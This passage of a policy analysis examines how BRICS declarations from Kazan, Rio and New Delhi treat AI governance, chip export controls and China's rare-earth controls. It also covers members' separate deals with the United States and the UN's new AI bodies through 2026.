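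| Trade measures inconsistent with WTO rules | Rejection and "joint actions" (9, 70) | "Serious concerns" (13) |
| Protectionist measures that deliberately disrupt supply chains | Opposition (83) | Opposition, in the same words (88) |
| Critical minerals | Cooperation between geological services (88) | Members' sovereign rights and right to regulate (92) |

Two omissions at Rio matter most for chips. The leaders dropped the Kazan declaration's claim to "the fullest possible exchange" of technology, along with its acknowledgement of members' own export-control obligations and its reference to Security Council Resolution 1540. In paragraph 40 they still want common rules for the security of digital supply chains, but they omit Kazan's opposition to unilateral actions that could undermine cooperation in that field, which was the easiest clause to apply to chip controls.

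Michigan Public's *BRICS nations push back as Trump warns of tariffs* (2025) offers one possible explanation. Oliver Stuenkel, a Brazilian scholar of international relations, thought the leaders "probably believed they could fly under Trump's radar" by not mentioning the United States. That would fit the omissions and the softer language on trade. But Stuenkel was talking about the whole declaration, and his remark does not show who removed the passage on export controls or why. The leaders were also less cautious elsewhere. They condemned the June strikes on Iran, though without naming the United States, which had taken part.

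Paragraph 14 is also firmer than the Kazan text. At Kazan the leaders condemned unilateral coercive measures only as one of several politically motivated obstacles to development. In Rio they condemned such measures directly, if "contrary to international law", and added "deepening the digital divide" to the list of harms. An Iranian hospital that cannot buy cloud services because of American sanctions is a clear example of this harm. An Egyptian company waiting for a chip licence is a less certain example, because Egypt is not under sanctions. The paragraph puts "inter alia" before economic and secondary sanctions, so a government could argue that it covers export controls as well, but its partners would not have to agree.

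### A different rule for minerals

In paragraph 92 the leaders affirm their sovereign rights over critical minerals and their right to enforce measures "necessary to pursue legitimate public policy objectives". They also want supply chains for these minerals to be reliable and fair, but such a right can include restricting exports. Indonesia, the newest member, banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would process it domestically. A WTO panel ruled against the ban in 2022, but Indonesia's appeal to the defunct Appellate Body left the ruling without effect.

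The United States could describe its chip controls in almost the same words, with national security as the public policy objective. BRICS members could respond that international law has long recognised a state's sovereignty over the natural resources in its territory, and that no similar doctrine covers manufactured goods. They could also point out that Indonesia restricts ore leaving Indonesia, while the American rules also cover chips leaving Taiwan. The territorial argument is stronger, but it concerns only the reach of American law and would not help a buyer whose chips were made in the United States.

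India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the summit that no country should use minerals or technology "for its own selfish gain or as a weapon against others", according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. The Free Press Journal's *BRICS Summit* linked the remark to concern over China's export restrictions. Unlike paragraph 92, Modi's principle would rule out using a dominant position in either market to pressure another country.

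### How members and outsiders read the texts

Modi called the AI statement "a positive step" and wanted AI governance to give equal weight to resolving concerns and encouraging innovation. In the same speech, he invited the leaders to an AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. The summit series began in Britain in 2023, outside the UN. The leaders had just warned against duplication but had left room for complementary forums, and India evidently meant its summit to be one of them.

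China's premier, Li Qiang, who attended in Xi Jinping's place, stressed stable supply chains and opposition to protectionism. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for commitment to building open world economy* (2025) also reports that he offered Global South countries 200 training programmes in AI and the digital economy over five years, which was more specific than anything in the joint text. Sun, writing for China's state broadcaster in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, emphasised that the statement was the leaders' first consensus document on the subject.

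Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) found the text close to Beijing's position. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China had opposed barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". BRICS leaders also used the words "barriers" and "supply chains", but did not blame monopolies or coercive measures. Brazil proposed the statement and had campaigned on concentration and digital sovereignty throughout its G20 presidency, so the resemblance does not make it a Chinese text.

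Later Chinese analysis is more explicit about restrictions. In *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作*, a Fudan University report on AI cooperation in the enlarged BRICS, Jiang (2026) lists as one motive for cooperation the wish to escape developed countries' technological constraints and monopoly over rules.

According to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, described the statement as a milestone, but no common BRICS rules on AI had taken shape. *Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation*, an article in a Moscow journal, presents this lack of uniformity as the BRICS model. It describes an "overlapping consensus", John Rawls's term for agreement between parties who have different reasons for it. Members could share an interest in digital sovereignty and in resisting technological dominance without adopting one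 law. This account of the Rio text is plausible, though such an agreement may not last if members' interests diverge, as they do over access to chips.

### President Trump's tariff threat

On the night of 6 July, President Donald Trump threatened an additional 10% tariff on countries that sided with what he called the "Anti-American policies" of BRICS. Bloomberg's *Trump Warns of 10% Tariff for 'Anti-American' BRICS Policies* (2025) reported that he allowed no exceptions and that emerging-market currencies and stocks fell the next morning. He did not specify which policies he meant, and nothing in the reports suggests that the AI statement provoked him.

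The declaration's careful wording did not prevent a confrontation with Trump, which began within a day. Lula replied to Trump that the world did not want an emperor. According to The Jakarta Post's *Lula tells Trump world does not want 'emperor'* (2025), an unnamed source told Reuters that the administration would impose the tariff only on countries that adopted policies it considered anti-American. The New Arab's *Trump says BRICS nations to get 10% tariff 'pretty soon'* adds that the source distinguished actions from statements like the leaders' declaration. On 9 July, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazil, which he linked to the treatment of Jair Bolsonaro, a former president then on trial over an attempt to overturn an election. OPB's *Trump sets 50% tariff rate for Brazil* (2025) reports that it was unclear whether the BRICS tariff would be added to the 50% rate.

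### Vagueness, sovereignty and severe risks

Critics could argue that the Rio AI statement commits nobody to anything. It contains no budget, deadline or new institution, and BRICS has moved slowly on AI before. The members adopted terms of reference for the AI study group only in 2025, about two years after Xi announced it. World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too* noted in 2024 that an earlier plan for an undersea cable bypassing the United States and Europe had not materialised. The leaders in Rio welcomed a proposal to discuss a feasibility study for another undersea cable.

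The leaders call the text a set of guidelines, invite other developing countries to contribute and remain "open to revisiting them". Broad wording may be reasonable if it allows eleven governments to agree on a common position, but it weakens the text most on access. The leaders are fairly specific about what AI developers should do, such as submit to bias audits and disclose what goes into their models, but much less specific about what they want from governments that control the supply of chips.

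A second objection is that sovereignty could protect governments that abuse AI at home. The leaders want AI governance to "operate under national regulatory frameworks". They also call for tools to flag disinformation quickly, partly because fake content can incite "social unrest". A government that decides what counts as disinformation could use such tools against its critics. The statement does not mention state surveillance or facial recognition, and no outside body would hear complaints.

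In the statement, the BRICS leaders say countries should exercise their digital sovereignty "while upholding fundamental rights". They also endorse UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as an example of an accountable framework. Under that recommendation, governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. These passages answer the charge that the leaders ignored rights altogether, but the recommendation is not binding and would not stop a government determined to violate those rights.

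The statement is weakest on severe risks. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the UAE had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Rio statement does not mention catastrophe or biological weapons, or discuss systems that escape human control. The phrases "long-term risks" and "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" could cover some of these dangers, and the planned UN scientific panel could study them. But the statement treats AGI mainly as a problem of who will own it.

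This gap also weakens the leaders' case for access, because the United States cites some of the same risks to defend its controls. At Kazan they had accepted a balance between access and non-proliferation, but in Rio the leaders asked for critical components without offering exporting states any assurance about how buyers would use them.

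## July 2025 to December 2026: members' conduct and the New Delhi declaration

At Kazan and Rio, BRICS leaders asked a great deal of governments outside the group and promised less themselves, mostly training, joint research and support for the United Nations. Members have acted on some of those promises. Their record on access to technology is harder to reconcile with the declarations. China restricts exports that other members need, while India and the UAE have made their own arrangements with the United States.

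### Grading the Kazan summit

The Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration (RANEPA), a state university in Moscow, grades how well members comply with commitments made at BRICS summits, including Kazan. Its researchers choose commitments from the summit's declaration and, for each one, give a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. Adding 1 to the average score and dividing by 2 gives a percentage. If five of ten members comply fully, four partly and one not at all, the average is (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4, which converts to 70% even though half the members fell short of full compliance.

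This method works poorly for the Kazan passages on AI. The leaders looked forward to cooperation on AI capacity in developing countries without naming a sum or a date, so a single training course might count as compliance. The method also works only for members' promises about their own conduct, so no BRICS member's score falls if the United States refuses a chip licence.

RANEPA also belongs to the state that chaired the Kazan summit and wanted it to look successful. Anyone can check its evidence, such as whether a ministry launched a programme on a given date. But the choice of commitments and the line between partial and full compliance are matters of judgement, and they can change the average considerably. Even a fair score would not show that a declaration caused anything, since China, for example, might have offered its 200 training programmes for the Global South without any BRICS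 text.

### AI bodies inside BRICS

China has moved faster on its own than BRICS has as a group. At Kazan in October 2024, Xi Jinping told the other leaders that China had recently set up a China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Centre. China could open the centre and invite partners without the consent of every member. The joint study group that Xi had announced in 2023 did not get its terms of reference until 2025.

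In 2025, BRICS industry ministers approved terms of reference for working groups on smart manufacturing and robotics, the digital transformation of industry, and small businesses. They also created a "Sovereign AI" initiative to strengthen cooperation on AI that countries control themselves. Brazil and China organised a high-level AI forum in Brasília.

Jiang writes that BRICS members cooperate on AI partly to upgrade their industries, gain more global influence and escape developed countries' technological constraints. The new bodies could serve the first two aims. They do less for the third, because a working group on robotics can spread know-how between factories but cannot supply chips.

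### Members at the UN

BRICS leaders had promised in Rio to help start two UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. The General Assembly established both by consensus in August 2025 and limited them to non-military AI, as the BRICS leaders had. BRICS foreign ministers, meeting in New York that September with India in the chair, reaffirmed that they would implement the Rio AI statement (BRICS, 2025).

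The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

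Members' conduct on this subject fits the declarations well and demands little of them. The panel summarises research and makes no rules. The Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, leads to a summary by its co-chairs. Neither body can require China to publish safety tests or the United States to grant a licence.

### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. S&P Global's *BRICS leaders shrug off Trump additional tariff threat* (2025) put the BRICS share of world reserves at 84%, but reserves are a poor measure of power in this market. China does around 90% of the refining, so even Brazil, which has very large deposits, depends on Chinese plants.

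On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The requirement applied to exports to every country, not just the United States, and Indian carmakers soon ran short of magnets. Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, cut its near-term production plans for its first electric car.

On 9 October 2025, China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over some goods made abroad, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of their value. For a chipmaking machine priced at €200 million, €200,000 worth of such materials would trigger this requirement. Officials would review case by case any exports for the most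 advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October, China suspended these rules for a year, before the 0.1% test had taken effect, but left the April controls in place.

China can be accused of inconsistency because it joined the other leaders in Rio in wanting to avoid barriers to AI supply chains, three months after putting such a barrier in place. The usual defence is that China was responding to American pressure, and the timing supports this. China's October rules came ten days after the United States extended its export restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries at least half owned by them, and China suspended the rules when the United States suspended that extension.

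Retaliation does not adequately justify the April controls, though. International law allows a state to take proportionate countermeasures only against a government that has wronged it, and India had not restricted chip sales to China. No WTO panel has found the American chip controls unlawful either. China's official reasons were national security and non-proliferation, the same reasons the United States gives. If those reasons justify China requiring licences for magnets, BRICS leaders cannot object to the American chip controls merely because they require licences. They would have to argue about how each government uses its licensing.

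### The UAE's and India's arrangements with the United States

In May 2025, two months before the Rio summit, the UAE and the United States agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati government promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. G42, the Emirati company building the campus, had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The licence-free treatment that the UAE received in July 2026 built on this relationship.

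India has also sought American hardware. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including the graphics processors used in data centres. The same month, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, which the UAE had joined in January. The declaration's supporters want to depend less on suppliers, mainly China, that could use that dependence to put pressure on them.

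Buying chips is compatible with opposing chip controls. A company in São Paulo can apply for a licence without endorsing the licence requirement. Most of what India has done is consistent with opposing the controls for the same reason. India's shortage of magnets also gave it a practical reason to look for other suppliers.

The UAE's case is more difficult because it agreed to help keep American chips from reaching China, so one BRICS member is helping to enforce restrictions aimed at another. The Emirati government could answer that refusing the terms would have left it without the chips and still not gotten China any. It could also point to the Rio AI statement, which leaves each country free to set its own AI policy. Neither government has broken a promise, because the leaders never agreed to turn down separate deals. But the deals weaken the group's bargaining position, because a government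 with good access has less to gain from a joint campaign against the controls and might lose its terms by leading one.

### Access through Chinese open models

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers have released powerful AI models openly, giving other members access that no summit text secured. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within days India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers so that users' data would stay in the country.

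A downloaded copy gives its owner independence, because the developer cannot switch it off and neither government can easily recall it. But the owner still needs chips to run it. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, so holding them in memory requires at least five H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. A service for millions of people needs many more. A government that relies on such models also depends on Chinese companies to keep releasing new versions.

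This is probably the closest any member has come to the open, adaptable models that the leaders encouraged in Rio. But the companies had their own commercial reasons, and DeepSeek released R1 almost six months before the leaders adopted the statement.

### India's year in the chair

India approached the 2026 chairship with some reservations about the group's trade politics. When Lula called a virtual summit in September 2025 to discuss the response to American tariffs, most members sent a president or crown prince. India and Ethiopia sent representatives (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *President Xi Jinping Attends Virtual BRICS Summit and Delivers Important Statement*, 2025). India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the meeting that some of India's largest trade deficits were with BRICS partners.

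India's main AI event of the year, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, took place outside BRICS. By 21 February, 89 countries and international organisations supported its declaration, according to a Gujarati-language note by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives the figure as more than 90. The United States and China both supported the declaration.

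The AI Impact Summit declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, called "chakras", one of which concerns wider access to AI resources. The participants also wanted humanity to share AI's benefits fairly. This was the G20's formula in 2024, and it places fewer demands on chip exporters than a commitment to provide access to components would. The United States could support such a text while rejecting global governance of AI, as Kratsios did again at the summit. India had gained far more supporters than BRICS could offer, but for a text with weaker wording.

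BRICS foreign ministers met in the same city on 14 and 15 May and could not agree on a joint declaration. Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over the Middle East, which India acknowledged by writing that "some members" held different views. Two of the governments present had been on opposite sides of a war earlier in the year, when the UAE helped the United States in its campaign against Iran.

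India issued a 63-point text on its own authority instead. TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement* (2026) nonetheless called it a joint statement, a mistake made easier by the official title, BRICS's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026). NDTV (2026) reports that the document welcomed the AI Impact Summit and committed members to implementing the Rio AI statement. Governments that could not agree about the Middle East apparently did not block the AI passage. Still, a member could later distance itself from that passage by saying it had never adopted the document.

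### The New Delhi declaration

The leaders met on 12 and 13 September 2026 and adopted their declaration on the first day. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports that they reached consensus after negotiations over the differences between Iran and the UAE. A source told RIA Novosti that the talks had lasted until four that morning (*Обсуждение декларации БРИКС продолжалось до четырех утра*, 2026). The declaration has 140 paragraphs, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026).

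Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that the leaders recognise AI's "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development "for all". They were similarly optimistic about development in Rio, where they called AI a "milestone opportunity" for a more equitable future. Xinhua's summary has only one sentence on AI, so it cannot show how the declaration's 140 paragraphs treat chips or export licences.

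The general principles in the opening paragraphs matter for AI too. In paragraph 7, as reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders affirm the UN's "central role" in the international system and respect for different "national systems and development pathways". The Rio position on AI rests on these principles, with the UN at the core and each country free to write its own rules. In paragraph 8, the leaders call for developing countries to have more say in global decisions. They also deplore attempts to undermine multilateral institutions by deliberately withholding assessed contributions, the payments that members owe. A UN short of money would struggle to run a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

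In paragraph 20, the leaders want the WTO's two-level dispute system restored immediately and new Appellate Body members appointed without further delay, according to Xinhua's Chinese text, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言* (2026). They asked for the same at Kazan. They also support Ethiopia's and Iran's applications to join the WTO. Membership would let Iran bring a trade complaint against the United States, but the complaint would face the same obstacles as China's complaint about chips.

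In paragraph 21, the leaders warn that a surge in trade restrictions could shrink world trade and disrupt global supply chains. These restrictions include indiscriminate tariffs, non-tariff measures and protectionism under an environmental pretext. An export licence is a non-tariff measure, so the warning can cover chips. In the Chinese text, however, it applies only to restrictions inconsistent with WTO rules, a condition that the matching sentence in the Rio declaration did not have. A government that objects to the American controls under paragraph 21 would first have to argue that they break those rules. China could use the same condition to defend its licences for rare earths.

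Other wording on trade changed little from the Rio declaration. Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) reports "serious concerns", the phrase the leaders also used in 2025, about unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures that distort trade and conflict with WTO rules.

The leaders also continued to oppose unilateral sanctions that are contrary to international law, according to RIA Novosti. This wording keeps the legal condition from Rio and its ambiguity. According to Govorit Moskva's *Лидеры стран БРИКС приняли декларацию по итогам саммита в Нью-Дели* (2026), they called for an end to unilateral and secondary sanctions. Secondary sanctions penalise companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned state. A chip licence requirement is not a sanction of this kind. An Indian cloud provider might refuse an Iranian customer for fear of secondary sanctions, even if Indian law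 allowed the sale.

### From New Delhi to China's chairship

The parliaments of BRICS countries addressed AI again on 27 October 2026. Their representatives issued a joint statement in New Delhi supporting equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). IANS's list of ten participating members does not include Saudi Arabia. About three weeks after the statement, the American licence requirement for Brazil and Indonesia took effect.

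China takes over the chair in January 2027, and the leaders in New Delhi declared full support for its presidency and for holding the 19th summit there. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China says the organisation would help developing countries and support the UN's work. Other members may ask how the proposal fits with their warning in Rio, three weeks before Li made it, that governments must avoid duplication in AI governance "at all costs".

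As chair, China will prepare the first draft of the next declaration and could bring back the language of its 2023 initiative, in which it blamed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures for disrupting the AI supply chain. Brazil and Indonesia now have a more direct reason to agree than they had in Rio. India and the UAE would also have to accept the wording, and both have an interest in protecting their better access to American chips.
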